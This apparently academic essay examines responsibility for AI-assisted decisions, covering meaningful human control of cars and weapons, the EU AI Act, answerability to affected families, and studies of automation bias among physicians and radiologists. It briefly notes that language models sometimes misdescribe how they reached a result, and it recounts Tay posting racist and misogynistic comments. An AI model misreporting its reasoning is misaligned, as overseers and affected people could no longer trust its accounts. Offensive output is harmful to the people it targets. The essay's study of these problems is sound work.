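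Tracing fails in a less obvious way. The driver knows that people will blame her if her car kills someone, but the advertisements have led her to overestimate what it can do. An engineer at the company knows exactly how badly the car predicts the movements of people next to stopped vehicles, but she doesn't feel responsible for the accident because the manual tells drivers to supervise. As long as nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone did roughly what their role required. If a manager read the engineer's report, realised that she would have to answer for the deaths, and still approved the car for sale, tracing is satisfied and the manager is largely responsible.

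### What someone has to understand

"Understanding what the system can do" could mean several things, and the theory doesn't specify which. The choice depends on what one thinks of the views already described.

Someone who holds the explanatory view would apply Degani and colleagues' standard for autopilots, under which the driver must be able to tell apart any two situations that call for different actions. In one situation, the car has detected the man and will slow down if he moves. In another, it has detected him and predicts with high confidence that he won't move. If the screen shows the same small figure in both, she can't do her job, however well trained she is.

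A reliabilist would ask for the car's track record. Suppose the driver has to intervene once in 50,000 kilometres overall, but once in every 200 times that the car passes a person on foot beside a stopped vehicle. A driver who knew only the overall figure would probably become complacent. If she also knew the narrower one, she would know when to take the wheel, even with no idea why the car is bad at this. So a record can satisfy tracing, provided the manufacturer breaks it down by situations that a driver can recognise.

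But she does have to recognise them. She has to see the hazard lights, the open cab door and the man carrying something, and realise what he is about to do. She is interpreting the present situation, and proponents of the hermeneutic view are right that neither a diagram nor a table of error rates can do that for her. She also has to finish at least three and a half seconds before the car reaches him.

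The tracing condition is worded in terms of a system's general capabilities, so it favours the record and the mechanism. An engineer could satisfy it without ever seeing this road. That is acceptable as long as the system tracks the relevant reasons by itself. Where it doesn't, someone on the spot has to compensate by reading the situation, and the worse the system tracks, the more they have to compensate. Tracking and tracing are therefore less independent than they look, because how much an operator must understand depends on what the system will miss.

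### Four properties to design for

Engineers complained, with some justice, that they couldn't build anything from these two conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group that includes van den Hoven, therefore proposed four properties that a system should have. Each of them would have changed something for the man with the triangle:

| Property | What it would mean for the car |
|---|---|
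| People have specified the morally loaded situations in which the system ought to operate, and it stays within them | The company decides whether the car may drive itself past people on foot at full speed. If not, it slows down or hands over well before it reaches them |
| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The driver knows that the car expects the man to stay put. The car allows for a driver who has looked away |
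| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The alarm sounds while she can still stop |
| Explicit links connect what the machine does to decisions by people who knew they were responsible | The company can identify who approved the car with this weakness, and that person knew at the time what was at stake |

The most useful idea, in the third row, is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The driver has complete authority over the car, since she may take the wheel whenever she likes. But in the last two seconds she has very little ability to control it, so her responsibility for those two seconds should be small too. She is more responsible for having watched the scenery, though the advertisements count in her favour. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for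 a system that she had little control over.

The same applies to office work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also give the example of a program that scores video interviews with job applicants. A manager who merely approves the program's list has the final say but hardly any control.

They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, even together. Each property comes in degrees, and they don't say how much of each is enough. They also concede that the boundaries in the first row will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals. The list still seems much more useful than a slogan, but these limits make it better for exposing a lack of control than for certifying that a system is under control.

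### What European law asks for

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 puts a similar demand into law for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many of those used in recruitment. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could create risks.

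Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

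These articles combine elements of all three views. Accuracy figures are part of a system's record, "capacities and limitations" could mean either its record or its mechanism, and interpreting the output is reading. The Act doesn't rank these kinds of understanding or specify what happens when an overseer has one but lacks another.

The provider has to make understanding possible, and the deployer has to choose people who are capable of it and support them. Neither article makes it an offence for the individual overseer to misunderstand. If the hiring manager signs a list that she can't interpret, a regulator would look first at the instructions she received, her training, and whether her employer gave her time to examine the list before signing.

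None of this applies yet. The main duties were to take effect in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment postponing them had entered into force. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle legislation. It also excludes systems used solely for military purposes, so it does not cover the weapons for which campaigners coined "meaningful human control".

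### Pressing a button when a light goes on

Early in the weapons debate, some people hoped it would be enough to keep a person "in the loop", so that no weapon fires unless somebody presses a button. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre objected in 2015 that this might amount to "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that pressing a button in this way isn't control, and their theory explains why.

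Suppose a soldier's screen draws a red frame around any vehicle that the software classifies as an enemy's, and he presses a button to attack whenever the frame appears. He is a cause of the attack, since it wouldn't happen without him. But the frame looks the same whether the vehicle carries troops or a family, and he has no other information. He would press the button in either case, so his decision adds nothing to the software's. He may also not know how often the frame is wrong. To convict him of a war crime, a court would normally have to find that he knew what he was doing and intended it, and a rule that declares him responsible in advance doesn't make that easier to prove.

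People who accept this still disagree about when the human decision has to come. Peter Asaro thinks that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders can exercise enough control beforehand, by following NATO's targeting procedures when they decide whether to send the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control needn't be close in time or space, but they doubt that present procedures are good enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider, though ordering her to know these things doesn't ensure that she will. The list includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law on the particular battlefield, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well she has trained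 the people monitoring it.

*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that people who use autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

### Miller's argument

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) thinks this uncertainty is a reason for caution but not always for prohibition. Control comes in degrees. A weapon that learns is less predictable than one that doesn't, but its users can limit the effect by stopping it from learning during a mission, giving it a small charge and a short range, and sending it only where there are no civilians. He also rejects Matthias's conclusion. If commanders know, or ought to know, that a weapon may do something unforeseeable and deploy it anyway, they are responsible for the harm, along with any designers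 and operators who had the same information.

Miller then asks how several people can share responsibility for one attack. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone sends back close-up pictures, analysts judge that he is burying one, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each does only part of the job, but they all aim to kill the man only if they know he is laying a bomb, and each relies on the others to have the same aim. So they are jointly responsible for the killing, and each is individually responsible for his own part. An army can write these responsibilities into its roles, and Miller thinks institutions can close many responsibility gaps this way, by creating duties that nobody had before.

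He would prohibit any lethal weapon that nobody can override once it is active. Where it would work, he prefers one that fires only when a person decides. Between these are weapons that fire by themselves unless a person stops them, and he thinks they may be acceptable in three kinds of situation:

- The people in charge have enough time and information to judge each target and, if necessary, call off the attack.
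- There are too many attackers to judge one by one, as when a large force of enemy aircraft approaches, but somebody can still decide whether to let the weapon begin and can stop it at any point.
- There is one attacker, close to civilians, and no time for anyone to make an informed judgment. But if nobody stops the attacker, a massive number of civilians will die.

When there are many attackers, a person can still have control at a less detailed level. Nobody examines each aircraft, but a person can understand the situation well enough to be responsible for starting the defence if they know that a large attack is coming and that there are no civilians below.

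The single attacker is much harder to accept as a case of control. Miller says that the operator could physically override the weapon but couldn't do so on the basis of an informed judgment. She is much like the soldier with the red frame, except that her button stops the attack instead of starting it. If anyone is in control, it is the commanders who decided in advance to use the weapon in such situations. Miller assigns them the responsibility, but then it is hard to see what the override adds, except that the operator can be blamed for not using it.

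### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The draft they considered in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Reaching Critical Will reported that some delegations had already complained that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

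In September, a group of government experts at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva agreed on a final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the report affirms the need for human control and judgment but leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The United States wanted flexibility on how to exercise human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

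The missing words cover most of what a person would need to judge anything: a mechanism that someone can explain, a record that someone has tested, some idea of what the weapon will do next, and a way to find out afterwards who decided what. Without them, a state could comply with the text by employing the soldier with the red frame and calling what he does judgment. Real judgment may require this knowledge whether or not the text lists it, but the states that wanted the list presumably expected others to take advantage of its absence.

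The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that members agreed instead on two more years of work. Experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

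### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Ben Green's objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) applies to most of these rules. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes as the policies require. He also argued that the policies therefore do harm. An agency can adopt a tool it knows is flawed on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes, and when she doesn't, the agency and the vendor can blame her.

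If Green is right about people's abilities, Article 14 looks rather optimistic, because someone who remains aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it. But he doesn't conclude that governments should remove people from the process. He wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that an algorithm is suitable for that kind of decision, and to produce evidence that its overseers can do their job. He would then let the public review the agency's case and reject it.

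Defenders of meaningful human control can reply that the operator was never supposed to supply all of that control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of systems that stop airliners from colliding. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally do what the system tells them, although they can override it. They aren't expected to assess its reliability in mid-air. Before flying, they must check that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, or have somebody check for them, and the designers must make such checks reasonably easy. If an engineer or inspector has failed them, responsibility goes back to that person. Control is thus shared among designers, who limit what a system can do; commanders, who decide where to use it; and operators, who deal with what is left.

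Accepting this reply means conceding a good deal to Green, because it implies that a rule which relies on the operator alone is bad. His proposal for agencies is one way of moving control upstream. The reply also has a weakness, because people who share control can each assume that another has it. The analyst and the drone operator work in one crew and know what they expect of each other, but the engineer and the driver of the car have never met. Sharing control between those two doesn't help close the gap unless the company passes on what the engineer knows and makes somebody responsible for acting on it.

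The people who produce and use a score of 17 are in much the same position. The developers know how often the tool is wrong, the county chose what it predicts, and the caseworker has the teacher's report. If she misreads the 17 as a measure of harm, whoever approved the wording of the county's page is more responsible for the mistake than she is. But if she had time to find out whether anyone was feeding the child and closed the report without trying, she is responsible for that.

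## Responsibility as answerability: giving an account to those affected

Suppose the caseworker makes the opposite mistake and sends an investigator to a family that was coping. The investigator looks in the fridge and asks the six-year-old whether anyone at home hits him. She finds nothing wrong, and the county closes the case. A week later the mother calls the hotline and asks why her family was investigated.

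The caseworker has done little wrong if we judge her by what she controlled and knew. She followed the county's procedure in good faith, and nobody had told her what went into the score. But the mother is asking for the reason for the visit, not whom to punish. If the caseworker replies that the computer gave the family a 17, she has named a cause of the visit without giving a reason for it.

### Responsible to whom

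The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, accepts Aristotle's two conditions but thinks they cover only one side of responsibility, that of the agent who is responsible for something. The agent is also responsible to someone, whom he calls the responsibility patient and who can rightly ask her why she acted as she did. Responsibility in this sense is answerability, which means being able and obliged to give an account to those affected.

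On this view, a caseworker who can't explain her decision doesn't know what she is doing, and she also fails the mother, even if the decision happens to be right. Coeckelbergh therefore values explainable software mainly as a way to help one person explain a decision to another.

Owing someone an answer is different from deserving blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person as answerable when others can intelligibly ask her to justify what she did. She becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify her conduct nor excuse it. *Owning Decisions* notes that knowledge and control are conditions for blame and punishment. The caseworker's ignorance can therefore protect her from blame, but she still owes the mother an answer, and part of that answer may have to be that she didn't know what the score measured.

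An operator can apply this before she acts by asking herself what she would say to the mother. If all she could say is "17", she should look for a better reason or get help. Coeckelbergh puts some of this duty on her employer. Operators need systems that are transparent enough for the purpose, and enough training to imagine what the people affected will want to know. He suggests asking those people what they want to know.

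### What counts as an answer

Coeckelbergh doesn't demand a complete account of the software. He cites research showing that people rarely give or expect the whole chain of causes and instead select what seems relevant to the listener. He also thinks we should probably ask no more of people who use AI than of anyone else.

The mother might ask, "Why did you send someone instead of ringing me first?" A chart of what each record added to the score explains the score but not that decision. A caseworker who had read the teacher's report could say that the boy had come to school hungry all week, that she had an hour to decide, and that she had no number for the mother. The mother can then dispute these reasons, which she may think are poor.

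The tool's record seems acceptable as part of an answer, provided the caseworker can also say why she thought this family resembled others with the same score. A defender of the reliability view might think the record is enough by itself. If the caseworker could truthfully say that judges had removed a child from 30 of every 100 families with this score, she would be giving the kind of answer that doctors give, and patients accept, when lithium is prescribed. But a patient has usually asked for help and can refuse the pills, whereas the mother had no say in the visit. She may also reply that her family isn't one of the 30.

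It is less clear whether she must also know why the tool produced the score. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues that when software advises a person, avoiding a responsibility gap often depends on whether she has access to the system's reasons. Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped devise the tracing condition, thinks explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing such gaps. The mother's question about the telephone supports him. But if she asks "Was it because of my sister?", nobody can answer honestly without testing the tool.

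Coeckelbergh leaves answering to people because he assumes that only humans can really give reasons. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* argues that our demands for answers from some devices are worth satisfying too, because devices that can't answer cut us off from one another. A chatbot could reply to the mother at midnight, but language models sometimes misdescribe how they reached a result, and a chatbot can't take responsibility for what the county does next time.

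### Narrative responsibility

In 2021 Coeckelbergh added the idea of narrative responsibility, which requires people to make sense together of what technology does to their shared life, as well as give reasons for individual decisions. *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age*, which develops a related idea from Ricoeur's work, describes a narrative as connecting events and non-events in a plot that attributes actions to the people involved.

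What the county failed to do matters a good deal to the mother. Nobody called her, and nobody had told the screeners whether to list a relative who lives next door. A computer log won't show that these things should have happened. To notice that they were missing, somebody has to know what a careful county would have done.

Coeckelbergh and Reijers argue in *Narrative technologies* that people make sense of technologies through narratives, and that technologies also help to shape those narratives. A score of 17 presents the mother as a danger before anyone has talked to her. If her county counts past contact against a family, as New York does, last week's visit will raise her next score. The next caseworker will then start with a worse story about her, partly because of the current caseworker's mistake.

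The values people use to judge a technology can shift too. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, gives the example of glass office doors, which lead people to expect openness at work and to value privacy less. If scoring families becomes routine, parents may come to see unexplained visits as normal and stop asking about them, even though the county has become no better at answering their questions.

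### Hermeneutic harm

A mother who never gets an answer may suffer long after the visit. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) call this hermeneutic harm, meaning the emotional and psychological pain of being unable, for a long time, to make sense of something in one's life. It is a secondary harm, like the trauma that can follow a mugging, but the original event needn't have been harmful in itself.

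Their account of sense-making comes from psychology. Everyone has general expectations about how the world works and how other people will treat them. When an event conflicts with these, a person can revise either her understanding of the event or her expectations. The mother expected the authorities not to bother parents who feed their children. She might decide that the school had mixed up two boys, or that the county can visit anyone. If neither fits what she knows, she may wonder for months what people have said about her.

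Rebera and colleagues mention a study of people who had lost relatives to unsolved murders. The justice system limited what they could find out, and this prolonged their grief. Rebera and colleagues also quote Babalwa Mhlauli, the daughter of a man tortured and murdered under apartheid, who told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

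Neither case involves software, but Rebera and colleagues think that AI makes such harm more likely, even when a system works as intended and its data are unbiased. In one of their scenarios, a hiring program rejects a highly qualified man. The company tells him that the model weighs a massive number of data points, but nobody can say which ones or how. In another, a bank's program refuses a woman a business loan. The bank sends her an enormous data file that she doesn't know how to open. Its technical staff then show her some of the model's thresholds but can't tell her precisely how particular details of her application affected the decision.

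She does better in a version where the bank manager goes through the application with her, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She still doesn't get the loan, and she may think the criteria unfair, but she can make sense of the refusal. The manager has also treated her with respect, which Rebera and colleagues doubt software can fully do. However, the bank bought the program to save managers the time these conversations take.

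Naming a culprit might have helped Mhlauli, but it won't help everyone. Rebera and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that brakes for a pedestrian, calculates that stopping would cause a pile-up behind it, and hits him. Suppose he learns exactly why the car did this, and a court convicts the manager who approved the rule. He may still be unable to accept that a machine weighed his body against other people's safety and chose to injure him. He expected never to be treated that way, and the conviction doesn't reconcile that expectation with what happened.

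Rebera and colleagues go too far when they claim that hermeneutic harm can't occur if other people meet all our expectations about how they ought to treat us. Bereavement is one of their own examples, and a widow whose husband died of a rare illness may be unable to make sense of his death even if she has no complaint against anyone. Their scenarios show only that AI can cause this harm, not how often it does. Whether AI raises the risk depends partly on what it replaces, since a bank that used to refuse loans in a one-line letter explained its decisions no better before it adopted AI.

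### Noah's wristband

The caseworker may be the wrong person to ask, or only one of several. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) use automated driving as an example to question the usual focus on a self-sufficient individual as the responsible agent. Kropp and Renner (2026) go further in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, arguing that responsibility in automated healthcare arises within arrangements of people and machines and doesn't belong to single actors, human or digital.

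Kropp and Renner construct an example from current research in which a boy called Noah learned to wash his hands conscientiously during the pandemic and later could not stop. His family joins a study of a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability. It gently signals him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge takes over. By now Noah's washing is close to automatic, while the wristband may adjust its own thresholds as it collects data. Kropp and Renner call this joint production of action co-agency, since it would be too simple to say that the boy decides and the device is a mere mechanism.

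The people involved may also change their goals because of the device. Suppose the data show that visitors cause Noah the most stress. His family could stop inviting anyone, and the wristband would signal less often, but his therapists would regard this as a failure because avoiding stressful situations reinforces his anxiety.

Kropp and Renner admit that under such arrangements the therapists, technicians and family may each assume that somebody else is responsible. In response, they propose seven guidelines, including calls for designs that people can revise later and for continual checks on how the sensors are calibrated. Therapists should be able to assess Noah's progress both with and without the sensor data.

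The example supports co-agency better than it supports Kropp and Renner's conclusion about responsibility. Suppose the wristband keeps signalling during a football match, and Noah is so embarrassed that he gives up therapy. He could ask the engineer why she hadn't allowed for exercise, the therapist why he hadn't told Noah to take it off for sport, and the head of the study why she relied on a device with so little comparative data for children. Each can answer for only part of the outcome. Kropp and Renner come close to conceding this when they point out that certain people, not AIs, authorise the introduction of AI.

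### Interpreting a situation and judging a person

A criminal court has to convict or acquit the defendant, so it can't only describe an arrangement. It still has to interpret, because judges can't observe an intention and must reconstruct it from what the defendant did and the circumstances. The legal scholar Ferry de Jong calls this a "hermeneutics of the situation".

Courts sometimes give little weight to how a defendant interpreted a situation. In 2001 a Dutch coach driver stopped at a cycle crossing for a mother and her five-year-old son. She reached the other side and made a gesture, which he took to mean that the boy was safely across too. The boy had fallen in the middle of the crossing, and the coach killed him. The Dutch courts, including the Supreme Court, held that the driver's understanding of the gesture was irrelevant.

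With automated cars, judges may first have to decide who is driving. A Dutch motorist was fined €230 for using a handheld phone at the wheel of a Tesla. He argued that the autopilot was driving, although he also said he held the wheel regularly because the system would otherwise switch off. On appeal he compared himself to a driving instructor, who may use a phone because the pupil is the actual driver. The court rejected the comparison, reasoning that the car wasn't fully automated, so a man who switched on its autopilot and used it was still driving.

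Co-agency describes the driver's journey rather well, since he and the car shared the steering. But the court had to decide what he owed other road users, and it could do so while accepting that the car had done much of the steering. Another Dutch court convicted a driver who had looked away for a few seconds because he believed his car was steering itself. The manufacturer isn't on trial in such a case, so the victim's family may learn from the verdict only part of what they want to know.

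### False and convenient accounts

If responsibility consists partly in giving accounts, it matters whether those accounts are true. Rebera and colleagues hold that, for making sense of an event, truth is secondary as long as an account is coherent and fits a person's other beliefs, though they add that a wildly untrue account is less likely to fit. The county could therefore spare the mother some distress by falsely telling her that it visits a few families at random. She might feel better, but she wouldn't find out that her sister's history had raised her score. Rebera and colleagues recognise that too much emphasis on psychologically satisfying explanations would help people who want to deceive, so the mother's peace of mind is a poor test of whether the county has answered her.

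People can also give accounts that excuse themselves. Coeckelbergh warns that those involved may misrepresent their own part. He discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to post racist and misogynistic comments in 2016 after users interacted with it. One group of researchers argued that the media's account served Microsoft's interests, and assigned most of the responsibility to the designers, the developers and whoever decided to release the bot. Coeckelbergh isn't sure why the users should be much less responsible, so people who agree on what Tay posted can still disagree about who was to blame.

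The relational view makes a particularly good excuse. The caseworker could say that the visit emerged from a network of teachers, databases and county policies. That would be true, but it wouldn't tell the mother what the caseworker herself did. Coeckelbergh insists that a relational approach must never be an excuse for evading responsibility, but people can still use it as one.

A better reply is that the mother doesn't have to accept the first account she hears. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that people are accountable to a forum if it can request information about their actions, discuss it with them and sanction them. The mother can contest the caseworker's account because she knows things the county doesn't. If the caseworker wrongly says the aunt lives with the family, for instance, the mother can correct her.

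Records help when the mother has no knowledge of her own. Suppose the caseworker says that she weighed the teacher's report carefully and used the score only as a check. The county's log shows that she opened the score at 2.10 and the report at 2.48, and ordered the visit at 2.50. These times make her account hard to believe, though they don't show what she was thinking. Coeckelbergh considers such records essential because many people work on a system at different times, and without records it may be impossible to reconstruct who did what.

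Liability gives the county a reason to answer even when the answer is embarrassing. If it had to compensate families whenever it couldn't justify a visit, blaming a network would cost it money. Such a rule would also work when several people share the fault. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers an employee who lets software evaluate job candidates because of company culture and lack of time. Others share moral responsibility for the results, so it isn't obvious whom to punish, but an organisation can pay compensation before anyone has settled that. Rebera and colleagues would go further and set up bodies to support people who suffer hermeneutic harm, regardless of how the harm arose.

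But the threat of liability can make people less willing to explain themselves. A caseworker who expects the mother to sue will probably talk to a lawyer, who will probably advise her to say little. The county could limit this effect by giving families a right to see the record, so that what the mother learns depends less on the caseworker's courage.

A right to see the record is of little use to someone who doesn't know it exists. Allegheny's investigators don't see the score, so a mother who asks only the investigator who visits her won't learn what part the score played. Some systems also act too fast for anyone to give reasons beforehand. Coeckelbergh mentions military systems and high-frequency trading, where people can only ask "Why?" when it is too late, and thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation there at all.

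## Whether understanding improves operators' decisions

We expect an operator to have understood something about the system, whether we hold her responsible for what she controlled or ask her for an account afterwards. That expectation is easier to defend if understanding changes what she does. Better understanding should lead her to follow the system more often when it is right and overrule it more often when it is wrong.

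The three views disagree about which kind of understanding would improve operators' decisions. On the hermeneutic view, operators should decide better if they have practice in reading an output against the rest of the case; on the explanatory view, if they know what produced the output; and on the reliability view, if they know how often such outputs are right. Researchers have run several hundred experiments in which people make decisions with a machine's help. Hardly any compare these kinds of understanding, but we can still learn a good deal from them.

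### Accuracy, trust and appropriate reliance

Researchers can measure how often people are right, how much they say they trust the system, or whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time and her software is right 90% of the time. If an explanation persuades her to copy every output, her accuracy rises to 90%, but she no longer catches any of the software's mistakes. Another doctor may say she distrusts the software but copy it anyway because she is short of time.

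Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, describe a study detailed enough to separate accuracy from reliance. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each one, they saw the answer of CORA, a language model that cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. From the published counts, one can sort the 736 decisions by who was right to begin with:

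| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 467 of 473 ended right | 31 of 48 ended right |
| Physician wrong at first | 110 of 171 ended right | 0 of 44 ended right |

Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64% of the 171 decisions where CORA was right and they were initially wrong. They kept their own answer in 65% of the 48 decisions where they were initially right and CORA was wrong. Someone who always copied CORA would have scored 100% and 0% on these two measures, but would have been right in 87.5% of all decisions, more often than the physicians were. A strict reliabilist could reasonably ask why the physicians were needed. One answer is that without them, nobody would notice if CORA got worse.

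The rate of automation bias depends heavily on the denominator. Physicians gave up a correct answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. That is 2% of all decisions, 18% of those in which CORA was wrong, and 35% of those in which CORA was wrong and the physician had first been right.

Published rates can therefore look further apart than they are. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists in a randomised trial adopted a harmful error from the model in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted its error in about a tenth of the cases where it made one.

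### Seeing how a model works

Early experiments supported the explanatory view less than its defenders had hoped. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, 1,250 of them in the first. They asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so any consistent difference between the groups came from how the researchers had presented the model.

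People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, and by that test they understood it. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. Relying on it more would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

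Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people a model that predicted apartment prices and added $350,000 for every bathroom. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the prediction was far too high. Anyone looking at the formula could see why, but the people who saw it corrected the prediction less than those who didn't. A second experiment, with lower prices, had the same result.

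Too much information seems to have been part of the problem. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Both changes resemble the start of the reading procedure, in which the caseworker commits to an expectation and notes a surprise. However, nobody trained the participants to read anything, and the evidence that estimating first helps comes from comparing separate experiments.

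A defender of explanations could argue that a formula is the wrong kind, since it shows people how the model works but not when it fails. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of single outputs. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening some out, had about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each had a chance to correct the other.

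On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw highlights on the words that most influenced its answer, according to LIME, they were right 88% of the time, and the difference was not significant. The other tasks gave the same overall result, and explanations written by an expert did no better.

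These averages combine two effects that largely cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations were persuading them. A highlighted phrase is a reason to believe the answer, and there is usually one even when the answer is wrong. On the book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes on that task without help.

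Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Showing the AI's confidence didn't either, so this result does not support the reliability view either.

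Relative skill mattered much more. In one of the pooled studies, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgment. If so, the people in the bird experiment succeeded because they knew about birds, regardless of how well they understood the algorithm. This fits the hermeneutic idea that a reader needs pre-understanding of the subject, though anyone who values expertise could accept this explanation without hermeneutics.

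### Professionals who receive wrong advice

One might hope that professionals would be harder to mislead than people recruited online. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category:

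| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and about 37 among very experienced ones, but even the very experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment also shows the risk of relying on a short record. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time will get ten in a row right about once in 35 tries, so ten successes were decent evidence that the product was wrong less than 30% of the time, but not that it was nearly always right.

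Training in the use of AI may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's reasoning score was 14 points lower than the other group's after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case.

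According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, so many of them could have avoided the errors by not looking. But the trial is weaker evidence against training than it first appears, because every participant had taken the course and a group without it might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI. One group of physicians received correct recommendations on all six cases, so some of the gap may reflect the help the other group lacked rather than harm from the errors.

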